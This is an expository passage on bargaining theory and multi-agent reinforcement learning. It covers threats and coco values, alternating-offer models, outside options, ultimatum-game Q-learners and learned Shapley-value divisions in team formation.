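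All of Wagner's agents have the same option to work alone, so his model doesn't test unequal bargaining power. It does show that the option can protect whoever would otherwise get the smaller share. If only one side could get more than the low share by working alone, that side would have no reason to accept the low share, and the division favouring the other side would disappear. The same thing happens in LaCroix and O'Connor's model when a strong agent's fallback exceeds L.

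### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learners find out what a demand earns only by making it. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, rebuilt the model of Axtell and colleagues with such agents. Each agent has a preference score for each of the three demands. After every encounter, all the scores shrink slightly, and the agent adds the profit it just made to the score of the demand it used. The agent is more likely to choose demands with higher scores, but it sometimes tries the others.

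Weisbuch ran this model with two tagged groups of 100 agents. If one group started with a preference for high demands, the population could settle on a lasting norm in which that group always demanded 70 percent and the other always demanded 30. This norm never developed from unbiased starting preferences, and Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but does not create it. This conflicts with Axtell and colleagues' claim that such norms can arise from chance events alone.

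The scoring rule may partly explain why the norms last. A demand's score reflects both how often an agent has made it and the payoffs it brought. With Weisbuch's settings, an agent that always gets half the pie builds up a score of 10 for the medium demand, while the scores of demands it never makes fall towards zero. The agent may therefore keep making a demand that a best-replying agent would give up.

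Agents in Weisbuch's model get nothing when their demands clash, whichever group they belong to. His results do not show whether a better fallback could create the initial bias needed for an unequal norm.

Unequal fallbacks may change which demand a Q-learner comes to prefer. Suppose its partner demands L = 4 half of the time and H = 6 the other half. Once the learner has tried both demands often enough, its estimate for L is about 4. Its estimate for H is about 3 if its fallback is 0 and about 5 if its fallback is 4. The fallback above which H has the higher estimate is the same as the one above which an agent that best-replies to remembered play would choose H.

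However, an agent's loss from trying H depends on its fallback. Against a partner that demands H, it loses 4 units if the fallback is 0 and nothing if the fallback is 4. An agent that experiments at a fixed rate will try H equally often in both cases. If it experiments more with demands whose estimates are close to the best one, as agents with a rule like Weisbuch's do, the better fallback will also make it try H more often. Its partner then sees more high demands and has more reason to concede, although the outcome also depends on how fast each of them adapts.

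## Threats that worsen the other side's fallback

An agent can also get a larger share by making its partner's fallback worse. In the ten-unit problem with fallbacks of 4 and 0, the Nash solution gives agent 1 seven units. If agent 1 could make agent 2 lose two units whenever they fail to agree, the fallbacks would be 4 and −2 and the solution would be 8 and 2. Agent 1 would gain as much as if it had improved its own fallback by two units. A threat is a commitment to impose such a loss if there is no agreement.

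### Nash's model of threats

Nash extended his theory to threats in 1953. In his model, each agent first declares what it will do if the negotiation fails, and it must keep its word. The payoffs from the two declared actions become the disagreement point. The agents then apply the Nash solution to that point.

The model is simplest when payoffs are transferable, meaning that the agents can pay each other in something they value equally, such as money. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set out this case. Let s be the largest total the agents can earn together. They earn s, and each gets its fallback plus half of the surplus, so agent 1 ends up with

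d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂).

Agent 2 gets ½s − ½(d₁ − d₂), where s is the total to be divided and d₁ and d₂ are the agents' fallback payoffs. For a given total, only the difference between the fallbacks affects the division. A threat that would lower its maker's fallback by one unit and the other agent's by three shifts this difference by two in the maker's favor. The maker's payoff therefore rises by one, even though carrying out the threat would hurt both agents.

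Agent 1 wants to maximize the difference d₁ − d₂, and agent 2 wants to minimize it. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even if the original game is not. John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. Here, agent 1 can guarantee that the difference is at least this value, and agent 2 can guarantee that it is no greater. Either agent may have to choose at random among its actions to do so.

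When payoffs are transferable, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both split the surplus equally, because any unit one agent gives up is a unit for the other. Several theorists built models of threats on different bargaining solutions, and Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that these models all give the same answer in this case.

### An attack that never happens

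Suppose two agents can each trade or attack, with the payoffs below.

| Row agent | Column agent | Payoffs (row, column) | Half the total | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | Trades | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Attacks | Trades | −1, −5 | −3 | 2 |
| Trades | Attacks | −1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attacks | Attacks | −2, −6 | −4 | 2 |

Each agent does better by trading, whatever the other does, so without threats or payments both trade and get 5.

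If the agents can make threats, the row agent should threaten to attack. Half the difference between its payoff and the column agent's would then be 2 whatever the column agent does, compared with 0 if the row agent traded. The column agent has no useful threat, because its attack would always lower both agents' payoffs by the same amount. Half the highest total payoff is 5, so the row agent gets 5 + 2 = 7 and the column agent gets 5 − 2 = 3. Both agents trade, and the column agent pays the row agent 2.

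The disagreement point leads to the same division. If the row agent attacks and the column agent trades, the row agent gets −1 and the column agent gets −5, a total of −6. An agreement yields 10, so the surplus is 16 and each agent gains 8 over its disagreement payoff.

Kalai and Kalai call this pair of payoffs the cooperative–competitive value, or coco value. If A and B are the two agents' payoff tables, any game is the sum of two simpler ones:

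(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The coco value comes from splitting a two-player game into a team game, in which both agents receive the same payoff, and a zero-sum game. An agent's coco value is the best payoff in the team game plus the agent's value in the zero-sum game.

Lloyd Shapley's older method starts from the most that each agent can guarantee itself. Kohlberg and Neyman use an example to explain why they prefer to start from the difference between the agents' payoffs. The row agent chooses Up or Down. Up gives payoffs of (1, 5) or (2, 4), depending on the column agent's choice, and Down gives both agents 0. The threat of Down raises the row agent's payoff from 1 to a coco value of 3. If Down instead gives the row agent -1 when the column agent plays its first action, the coco value falls to 2.5. Shapley's method gives 3.5 in both versions because it counts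 both the protection the row agent gets from Up and the punishment it can inflict with Down, although the agent can't play both at once.

A threat can also be ordinary competition. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog sellers each choose between the airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and the beach, where they buy 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2, and they split the demand if they choose the same place. Together they earn the most, $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. Each seller's best threat is to go to the beach regardless, and if both did, they would earn $50 and $100. The coco value is therefore $95 and $145, so the second seller pays the first $55.

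Information can make a threat stronger. Suppose sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, beach demand is 200 on sunny days and zero on cloudy ones, and only the first seller knows the weather in advance. Kalai and Kalai calculate a coco value of $115 for the first seller and $145 for the second, assuming that the sellers share information when they cooperate. If both knew the weather from the start, the total would still be $260, but the same formula would give the first seller $100 and the second $160. The first seller gains $15 when the second doesn't know the weather, because the second can't threaten to go to the beach on sunny days and the airport on cloudy ones.

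The formula does not limit how much an agent can extract with a threat. If the row agent's attack in the trading game did ten more units of damage to the column agent, the coco value would give the row agent 12 and the column agent −2. The column agent would pay 7 units to be allowed a trade worth 5. An agent can therefore profit from finding ways to do more damage, and the essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explores rules that reward this less.

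### Threats in games with many states

In a stochastic game, the agents' actions affect both their rewards and the state they face next. In *Coco-Q*, Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) extended the coco value to such games and showed that a variant of Q-learning can learn it.

For every state and pair of actions, the algorithm estimates what each agent will eventually get. When the agents reach a new state, the algorithm treats that state's estimates as the payoff tables of a one-shot game and calculates the game's coco value. It then moves the estimate for the actions just taken towards the reward plus the discounted coco value.

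Suppose that before the trading game, the column agent decides whether to enter it. If it stays out, both agents get 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering is worth 6.3 to the row agent and 2.7 to the column agent, a total of 9. The column agent's best threat is to stay out. Both agents then get the same payoff, so the coco value of this earlier state splits the 9 equally, giving each agent 4.5. The row agent pays the column agent 1.8 to enter, and the column agent later pays the row agent 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting. The row agent gains nothing from its ability to attack because the column agent can avoid an attack by staying out.

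Nash-Q, which uses a Nash equilibrium in place of the coco value, has a weaker convergence guarantee than Coco-Q. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that Nash-Q converges if the games that arise during learning meet certain restrictions. In one of their two test grids, it converged consistently even though those restrictions did not hold. Coco-Q always converges because, as Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, the sum and the difference of the two agents' values can be updated separately. The sum behaves like the value for a single agent maximising the total, and the difference like the value of a zero-sum game. Repeated updating leads each to a unique answer.

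### Threats by coalitions

With three or more agents, groups can make threats together. The economist John Harsanyi extended Nash's model to this case in 1963, and Kohlberg and Neyman give a simple formula for the result, the Harsanyi–Shapley value. The formula treats each coalition as one player against everyone else. A coalition's threat power is the largest difference it can guarantee between its own total payoff and the others' total. For the coalition of all agents, it is the largest total payoff they can achieve. For each agent, the formula averages the threat powers of the coalitions of each size that include it, then averages those results over all sizes. In the trading game, the row agent alone has a threat power of 4 and the two agents together have 10, so the row agent's value is the average, 7, as before.

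Chen and colleagues study two ways to apply this formula to stochastic games. In HS-S, each coalition can keep up its threat for the rest of the game. In Coco-S, which generalises Coco-Q, a threat lasts for one step and the agents then receive their usual values for the next state. The two methods always give the same result for two agents but can give different results for three.

In one example, agent 1 alone decides whether to leave a state in which nobody earns anything. If it leaves, agents 1 and 3 each earn 1 in every later round, and agent 2 loses 2. With a discount factor of 0.5, leaving at once is worth 1 to agents 1 and 3 and −2 to agent 2.

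| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-S | 1.33 | −1.67 | 0.33 |
| Coco-S | 1.25 | −1.75 | 0.50 |

The total is 0 whether agent 1 leaves or stays, so the agents can stay where they are while agent 2 pays the other two. Agent 3 receives a payment even though it has no decision to make, because it would have earned money if agent 1 had left. Its payment is smaller under HS-S than under Coco-S, because agents 1 and 2 can threaten to deny it that income forever rather than for only one round.

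### The test games

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with Correlated-Q and a maxmin method. Correlated-Q looks for a correlated equilibrium, in which agents coordinate through a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. The maxmin method gives each agent only what it can guarantee by itself.

In the escape room, two of three agents must hold a lever while the third leaves. The agent that leaves earns 10, and the other two lose 1 each. HS-S and Coco-S both give each agent 2.67, so the one that leaves must transfer about 3.67 to each of the others.

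In the Coordination game, agents A, B and C cross a grid to separate goals worth 100 each. The game ends as soon as any agent reaches its goal, and B starts closer to its goal than A and C do to theirs. B could therefore finish first and leave the others with only the penalties for their moves. A and C transfer some of their reward to B so that it waits and all three can finish together.

| | A | B | C |
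|---|---|---|---|
| Earned on the grid | 94.0 | 97.6 | 94.0 |
| After side payments, HS-S | 62.0 | 161.6 | 62.0 |
| After side payments, Coco-S | 49.8 | 185.9 | 49.8 |

The methods identify the same agent as strongest, but they differ in how large its advantage is and in how they spread the payments over the route. In the first state, A and C each pay B 7.6 under Coco-S, while B pays 0.2 under HS-S. Chen and colleagues find the Coco-S payments easier to interpret because each one reflects the agents' positions at that moment.

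In the Friend-or-Foe game, the weakest agent starts two steps from a shared goal worth 100. The other agents start one step from it, but they also have their own goals worth 1,000, three steps away. Once they head for those goals, the weak agent can end the game by taking the shared one. Both methods require the weak agent to pay the others to move away, but the amounts differ considerably.

Correlated-Q converged in only two of the games. In one, a two-agent game of Chicken in which mutual defection is the worst outcome, it produced mutual cooperation half the time, while HS-S and Coco-S produced it every time. In the other, a four-agent version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it sent every agent towards a shared goal that only one could reach, for an expected payoff of 24 each. HS-S and Coco-S had the agents pay one another to go to separate goals, which earned them more. Part of the gap arises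 because these two methods assume that the agents will honour the payments, while Correlated-Q has no payments.

All the methods calculated their results from a complete description of each game. The experiments therefore test what the values are and whether the calculations converge, but not whether agents would find these threats by trial and error.

### When the other side refuses to pay

If the column agent in the trading game refuses to pay, the row agent can attack and get −1 or trade and get 5, so it would rather trade. A column agent that foresees this will refuse, and both will get 5. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that equilibrium analysis dismisses the threat to attack as not credible, but argue that a cooperative process can't ignore it. Their argument is plausible only if the row agent can commit to attacking before the column agent decides.

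Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, discusses the same difficulty for governments that threaten war. A government that does not want to fight has to show that it would be forced to. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of the threat. That essay also considers an AI system that can predict people but is opaque to them. The people may have the advantage, because the system can verify their commitments but they can't verify the system's.

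The hot-dog sellers don't need to commit to their threats. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so each has reason to believe the other will go there if they fail to agree. The coco value counts this threat the same way as the row agent's attack, so an observer can't tell from the value which of the two would work without a means of commitment.

If a threatener would enjoy carrying out a threat, the other side will believe it but has little reason to pay, because the threatener may take the money and attack anyway. Regular payments with no known last round can solve this, since an attack would end them. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-shot model.

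### Payments that both sides must honour

If the agents in the trading game can't make payments, the row agent gains nothing even from a fully credible threat. Each agent does best when both trade, so the column agent has no better agreement to offer.

Even when agents can pay each other, the payments need enforcement. Under the hot-dog sellers' agreement, the first seller earns $40 at the airport and the second owes it $55. If the payment is due in the evening, the second seller gains by keeping the money. If it is due in the morning, the first seller can take the $55 and go to the beach, where it earns $50 instead of $40. They need a contract that makes the payment depend on where the first seller goes.

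Contracts alone don't guarantee the coco value either, because games with contracts and voluntary commitments have many equilibria, as Kalai and Kalai note. They recommend the coco value mainly to arbitrators, or to parties who want to arbitrate for themselves, and don't claim that it describes what negotiators do.

### Would a reward learner find the threat?

Coco-Q's update rule already calculates how useful threats are, so an agent doesn't have to discover this itself. An ordinary Q-learner learns only from its own rewards. Suppose that in each round the column agent first decides whether to pay 2, the row agent sees this and decides whether to attack, and the column agent always trades. If both agents value only the current round, the row agent will learn that after a refusal trading earns 5 and attacking earns −1, so it will stop attacking. The column agent will then learn that refusing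 earns 5 and paying earns 3, so it will stop paying.

A row agent that never attacked after a payment and attacked after more than a fifth of refusals would teach the column agent to pay, but it would have to accept losses first. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of 5 for refusing, three consecutive attacks would lower the column agent's estimate to 4, then 3.1, then 2.29. Paying would look better only after the third attack. By then the row agent would have given up 18 units, and it would need nine payments to earn them back.

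The row agent is unlikely to find this strategy by chance. The column agent keeps refusing after the first two attacks, so the row agent observes no effect from them. If the row agent attacks at random after one refusal in twenty, the chance that it attacks after each of any given three consecutive refusals is 1 in 8,000.

The row agent would also have to keep carrying out the threat. The column agent will occasionally experiment with refusing, and three refusals without an attack would raise its estimate of the payoff from refusing from 2.29 to 3.02, enough to make it stop paying. Each attack that prevents this loses the row agent 6 units, so a learner that looks only at the current round will count attacking as a mistake. An agent that took the column agent's learning into account could accept the same loss to secure later payments, which is how extortion in repeated games can be profitable.

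## Who proposes, who can wait and who is needed

Two agents with equal fallbacks and no way to harm each other can still end up with unequal shares. One may get to make the first offer, lose less by waiting, or have more partners to choose from. The weighted Nash solution puts all such advantages into the exponent p without explaining them. A move-by-move model of the negotiation can derive p.

### Taking turns to make offers

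In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Party 1 makes the first offer. Party 2 either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer, and they can go on like this forever. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ₁ for party 1 and by δ₂ for party 2. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1, and a higher one means the party is more patient.

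Let a be the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and b the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes. If party 2 refuses an offer, it can get b one round later, which is worth δ₂b now. Party 1 therefore has to offer δ₂b and has no reason to offer more. By the same reasoning, party 2 has to offer party 1 δ₁a. This gives

a = 1 − δ₂b and b = 1 − δ₁a,

and substituting the second equation into the first gives party 1's share when it goes first:

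a = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, party 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or 0.714. If the discount factors are swapped, it gets 0.1/0.28, or 0.357. Party 2 accepts the first offer in both cases, but the division still depends on how much each party would lose by waiting. Patience matters more here than going first. The party with the factor of 0.9 gets 0.714 when it makes the first offer and 0.643 when the other party does.

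These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each party's plan is a best reply from every point the negotiation could reach, even those it never reaches. This is stricter than payoff stability. Suppose party 2 plans to refuse anything below 0.9. If party 1 expects this, it can do no better than offer 0.9, so the division is payoff-stable. But party 2's plan is not credible, because if party 1 offered 0.8 instead, party 2 would gain by accepting, since 0.9 a round later is worth only 0.72 to it.

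Rubinstein proved that only one division passes the stricter test. Rasmusen (2001) credits John Sutton and Avner Shaked with an easier proof. The proof compares the highest and lowest shares that party 1 could get by proposing in any equilibrium that passes this test. When party 2 proposes, it can keep at least 1 minus δ₁ times party 1's highest share. When party 1 proposes, it must therefore offer party 2 at least the discounted value of that amount, so party 1's highest share can't exceed the value given by the formula above. The same steps show that its lowest share can't fall below that value, so the two shares are equal.

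The form of the waiting cost also matters. Suppose each round costs a party a fixed amount instead of a fraction of its share. Rubinstein showed that party 1 then gets the whole pie if its cost is lower than party 2's, and an amount equal to party 2's cost if its own is higher. With ten units to divide and costs of 0.1 for party 1 and 0.2 for party 2, party 1 gets all ten. If the costs are swapped, it gets 0.1.

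When the parties take turns making offers, the equilibrium is unique only if they can divide the pie finely. Suppose they divide ten units, can offer only whole units and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Every split from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1 is then a subgame perfect equilibrium. For example, both may expect party 2 to get 7 no matter who proposes. If party 1 offers 6, party 2 refuses, because 7 a round later is worth 6.3 now. Each party loses less than one unit by waiting a round, so neither has a reason to give up a unit to avoid the delay. Many simulations allow only a few possible demands, so they can again have many stable divisions even when the agents take turns.

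### What happens when offers come faster

The first proposer's advantage depends on how long the other side must wait to make a counteroffer. The table shows what the more patient party gets as the parties make offers more often, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 for a full period.

| Time between offers | Patient party proposes first | Patient party proposes second |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 0.714 | 0.643 |
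| Half a period | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| A tenth of a period | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| Close to zero | 0.679 | 0.679 |

The advantage of going first disappears, leaving the advantage of patience. Party 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where each party's r is its rate of impatience, −ln δ. This is the weighted Nash solution with fallbacks of zero and p = 0.679. The exponent p can therefore come from patience, as it came from sample size in Young's model. If the parties are equally patient, p is 1/2 and the division approaches the ordinary Nash solution.

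Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared parties who settle because they are impatient with parties who settle because they fear that the talks will break down after a refusal. In both cases the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but only "with the proper disagreement point chosen". That point is what the parties receive while the talks are deadlocked if they are impatient, and what they receive after a breakdown if they fear one.

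### An outside option is not a fallback

Whether a payoff of 4 helps party 1 depends on when it can collect the payoff. Suppose two parties with discount factors of 0.9 divide ten units, and party 1 receives an income of 0.4 units in each round without an agreement. This income would be worth 4 if the deadlock lasted forever. The equations for the two proposers' shares become

a = 10 − 0.9b and b = 10 − 0.9a − 0.4,

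so party 1 gets 7.16 if it proposes first and 6.84 if it proposes second. Both figures approach 7 as offers come faster, which is the Nash solution with fallbacks of 4 and 0.

Now suppose that party 1 receives nothing during a deadlock but, after refusing an offer, can leave for good and take 4. Without this option, it would get 5.26 if it proposed first or 4.74 if it proposed second. Both are more than 4, so party 1 will not leave, and party 2 has no reason to offer it more. The division still approaches 5 and 5.

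But if party 1 has an outside option worth 6, it would take that rather than accept 5, so party 2 has to offer 6. Party 2 doesn't have to add half of what remains, because party 1 can't expect a better deal by refusing.

| Party 1's alternative | Party 1's share | Party 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Deadlock income worth 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Outside option of 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deadlock income worth 6 | 8 | 2 |
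| Outside option of 6 | 6 | 4 |

Economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs, which would make the third row 7 and 3. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested that approach against the prediction from strategic play that an option matters only if its holder would otherwise leave. The strategic prediction performed well in comparison.

In the Nash demand game, incompatible demands end the round at once, so the payoff for failure counts in full. If a designer instead lets learning agents keep making offers, and lets one of them end the talks for a payoff of 4, the theory predicts an even split between equally patient agents. An experimenter who saw an even split might wrongly conclude that the favoured agent had failed to learn to use its advantage.

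Parties can sometimes influence what they receive during a deadlock, as when a union decides each week whether to strike. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties play a separate game in every round without an agreement. If the parties are patient enough, the model can have many perfect equilibria, and in some of them the parties delay agreement even though they are rational and fully informed.

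The order of moves can also favour the second party. In Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015), both parties can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. With a common δ, a long horizon and costs close to zero, the first proposer gets δ/(1 + δ) and the second party gets 1/(1 + δ), the reverse of Rubinstein's result. When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.474, compared with 0.526 in Rubinstein's model.

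### Networks that learn to refuse

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks to make alternating offers in self-play. In the simplest version, a proposer could offer either an even split or a tenth of the pie, and the pie shrank by a tenth after each refusal. Early in training, the second party earned little. It then learned to refuse the opening offer, and its reward rose while the first party's fell.

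We would expect this if the second party makes the last offer before a deadline, as in Chang's illustrative six-round game. In the last round, that party can keep 0.9 of whatever is left. Working backwards, it should refuse even an equal split in the first round, because keeping 0.9 of the pie a round later is worth 0.81 to it. The first party can't prevent this, because the rules allow it to offer at most half.

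In a harder version with several issues, one network at first accepted almost anything. After about 1,600 training epochs, it learned to let some negotiations fail, which gave both sides a reward of −1. The other network then made better offers. Chang calls this a non-credible threat because refusing also lowers the refusing network's own reward. But that loss is limited to the current negotiation, and the refusal changes what the other network learns to offer in later ones.

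The row agent in the trading game had the same incentive to attack, but it lost six units with each attack and changed nothing at first. A learner loses little by refusing a poor offer, so it is more likely to refuse often enough to see the benefit. Chang gave both parties the same discount factor, so these experiments don't test whether a more patient learner gets more.

### One offer, take it or leave it

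If there is only one round, as in the ultimatum game, the proposer has the strongest position the rules can give it. A responder that refuses gets nothing, so if it cares only about its payoff in that round, it should accept any positive offer, and the proposer can keep nearly everything.

When learning agents play the ultimatum game many times, a responder can refuse now to get better offers later. In *Decoding fairness*, the proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pie, and the responder independently chooses one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it will accept. Both are Q-learners that observe the two choices from the previous round. They mostly end up with equal splits if their learning rate is low and their discount factor is high, for example 0.1 and 0.9. If they forget quickly or value only the present, low offers usually prevail.

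Whether a responder gains by refusing low offers depends partly on its discount factor. Suppose it keeps refusing offers of 0.3 until the proposer switches to 0.5 for good. The responder loses 0.3 with each refusal and gains an extra 0.2 in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, it comes out ahead if the proposer gives way after four refusals or fewer. With a factor of 0.5, it loses more than it gains even if it has to refuse only once.

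The size of the low offer matters for the same reason. If it is 0.1, the responder can refuse up to 15 times without ending up worse off. If it is 0.45, the responder only breaks even after a single refusal. The simulations in *Decoding fairness* follow this pattern. Nearly all choices were for an equal split when the low offer was 0.1, about 80 percent when it was 0.25, and about half when it was 0.45.

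The agents learn by trial and error rather than by making this calculation. In roughly the first 60,000 rounds, they give up the choices that often lead to failed deals or poor rewards. Responders then occasionally try asking for half. Some proposers raise their offer in response, and the pair stays at the equal split. Others don't, and the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. Once a pair prefers one outcome, occasional experiments rarely change that.

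In the main version of *Decoding fairness*, the agents swap roles after every round, which makes it a poor test of the proposer's power. Two agents who always offer and accept 0.3 earn 0.7 and 0.3 in alternate rounds, so each averages 0.5. With fixed roles, the responder would get 0.3 every time. The paper also reports results for fixed roles, and the proportion of equal splits was much the same.

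Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, also used fixed roles. They report a share of about 85 percent for equal offers and demands among agents that learn only from their payoffs, with a low offer of 0.3. If the remaining rounds all end in accepted low offers, the proposer averages 0.53 and the responder 0.47. This split favors the proposer much less than the 0.7 to 0.3 split that the one-round theory predicts for these options. However, Zhang and colleagues credit this baseline to *Decoding fairness*, and all five of that study's researchers also worked on the 2026 study, so the result is not independent confirmation.

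The 2026 study adds a case in which the equal split disappears. Zhang and colleagues let the proposer observe only its own last offer, while the responder still observed both previous choices. When both agents learned only from their payoffs, they settled on the low offer almost every time.

A likely reason is that the proposer can no longer tell a round where the responder accepted 0.3 from one where it demanded half, so it can't learn to raise its offer specifically after a refusal. The original setup reveals too much, because the proposer sees the responder's exact threshold, while a real proposer usually learns only whether its offer succeeded. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where changing what the players observe changes how their behaviour develops.

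Zhang and colleagues restored equal offers by giving the responder an extra reward whenever both payoffs were the same. When this reward was large enough and weighted heavily enough, the proposer learned to offer half, even though it was still rewarded only for its own payoff. The extra reward gave the responder a reason to refuse low offers, so it worked much like a commitment to refuse them.

### Identical agents with unequal wages

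Unequal results can arise without differences in patience or position. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) models a hiring market in which all firms and candidates have the same skills and patience. They meet at random and bargain over a surplus of 1, and each side is equally likely to make the first offer. After a refusal, either can leave and look for another partner.

The candidates belong to two types that differ only in their strategies. All agents have the same discount factor δ, and an agent that leaves keeps a fraction τ of the value of a new match. Kamp and Fish describe τ as a cost, but in their inequalities a higher τ makes leaving more attractive. If δ is 0.9, τ is 0.4 and the types are equally common, Kamp and Fish's theorem allows a subgame perfect equilibrium in which one type gets 0.71 of the surplus and the other gets 0.08.

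A candidate of the second type can't escape by changing firms, because the next firm will offer it the same terms. The norm makes its outside option poor, which in turn helps sustain the norm. If a candidate or firm departs from the expected terms, the other side switches to a tougher strategy that is credible given everyone's alternatives. The same market also has equilibria in which both types get equal wages.

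Kamp and Fish's learning results cover a separate game with two players, one or two rounds and no outside option, so they don't show that agents would learn these strategies in the full market. Both players use Follow the Regularized Leader, which at each step chooses the strategy that would have earned the most so far, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. Unlike Q-learners, the players therefore learn what every strategy would have earned.

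In the one-round version, the responder's final share is the lowest of the proposer's initial offer, the responder's initial threshold and the responder's reference threshold. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the responder gets 0.3. In the two-round version, two candidates who both start with an offer of half from the same firm can end up with very different wages because their initial strategies differ. If shares come in sixteenths, one candidate can get 1/16 and the other 15/16.

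These results require a penalty based on the ℓ₁ norm, a high enough learning rate and a rule that breaks ties in favour of the highest offer or threshold. Kamp and Fish also prove that the algorithm has no regret, meaning that in the long run its average payoff is at least as good as that of the best fixed strategy. But that proof uses a penalty based on the ℓ₂ norm, so they haven't shown that the no-regret version produces the unequal wages.

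The inequality comes from an initial bias, as in Weisbuch's model, where learning preserved the bias but did not create it. When agents are identical, an unequal division may reflect how the designer initialised them more than it reflects bargaining power.

### Who is needed for a winning team

With more than two agents, an agent's bargaining position also depends on how many teams need it. In an example adapted from *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament, and a government needs 51. Any two parties can form a government, so the party with 2 seats is as useful to a potential partner as either of the large ones.

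The Shapley value measures this by considering every order in which the parties could join a coalition one at a time. A party is pivotal in an order if its joining gives the coalition enough seats for the first time. In a game where coalitions either win or lose, a party's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal. Here the second party to join is always pivotal, so each party has a value of 1/3.

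If one seat moves from the smallest party to one of the large ones, the parties hold 50, 49 and 1. The two smaller parties can no longer govern without the largest, which is now pivotal in four of the six possible orders. Its value doubles to 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each. A small change in resources can therefore change bargaining power a lot or not at all.

The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole gain and satisfies three further axioms: agents that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares, an agent that never contributes gets nothing, and an agent's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each. Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether agents that were not given these axioms would learn to divide gains according to the Shapley value.

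Five agents had different weights, drawn from a normal distribution around 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15. In one environment, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, they received their shares and everyone else got nothing. If any member refused, the game either continued with a new random proposer or ended with no reward. In the other environment, agents moved around a grid and formed a team by standing on the same coloured patch and making compatible demands.

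Bachrach and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights, then tested them on new sets. In both environments, most agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values. The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text. The agents also earned more than simple programmed negotiators in the same positions. A bot that based its offers and decisions on Shapley values got 18.5 percent of the reward on average, and one that used weights got 17.8 percent, while the trained agents got 20.3 percent. Five agents can't all average more than 20 percent, so the last figure must be somewhat imprecise.

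The agents' shares matched the Shapley value less closely when power was very unequal. Strong agents still got more than weak ones, but by less than the Shapley value predicts. In a second experiment, Bachrach and colleagues included sets with equal weights, and the overall match improved. This is weak evidence for the Shapley value in particular, because any rule that treats identical agents alike would give each of them a fifth.

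Bachrach and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. An even smaller network learned to predict the Shapley value accurately when it trained on the correct answers, which suggests that the agents' networks were not too small to represent it. The same gap appeared when the agents received everyone's Shapley values as an input, which suggests that an inability to work out their own positions was not the cause. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the learning process, in which each agent maximises its own reward under specific rules while the others keep changing.

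The rules alone don't seem to explain why the learned shares are more equal. Bachrach and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for a ten-round version of the proposal game in which two agents have weights of 0.4, three have weights of 0.2, and a team needs a total weight of 1.

| | Each agent with weight 0.4 | Each agent with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.300 | 0.133 |
| Equilibrium of the proposal game | 0.315 | 0.124 |

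In this case, the equilibrium is slightly less equal than the Shapley value, while the trained agents' shares were more equal than it. Very unequal sets were rare in training, so the networks may have carried over behavior learned in more typical games, where everyone's share is close to a fifth. Training on more of the very unequal sets would test this.

An agent that many teams need can still lose its advantage if the others don't have to wait for it. Bachrach and colleagues also used the grid to move the starting point of the agent with the highest weight, without changing that weight, from the edge of a patch to as many as ten squares away, while the others started near a patch. The agent's share fell significantly as the distance grew, because the weaker agents had time to form a team without it. Its Shapley value stayed the same, since that depends only on which teams can win.

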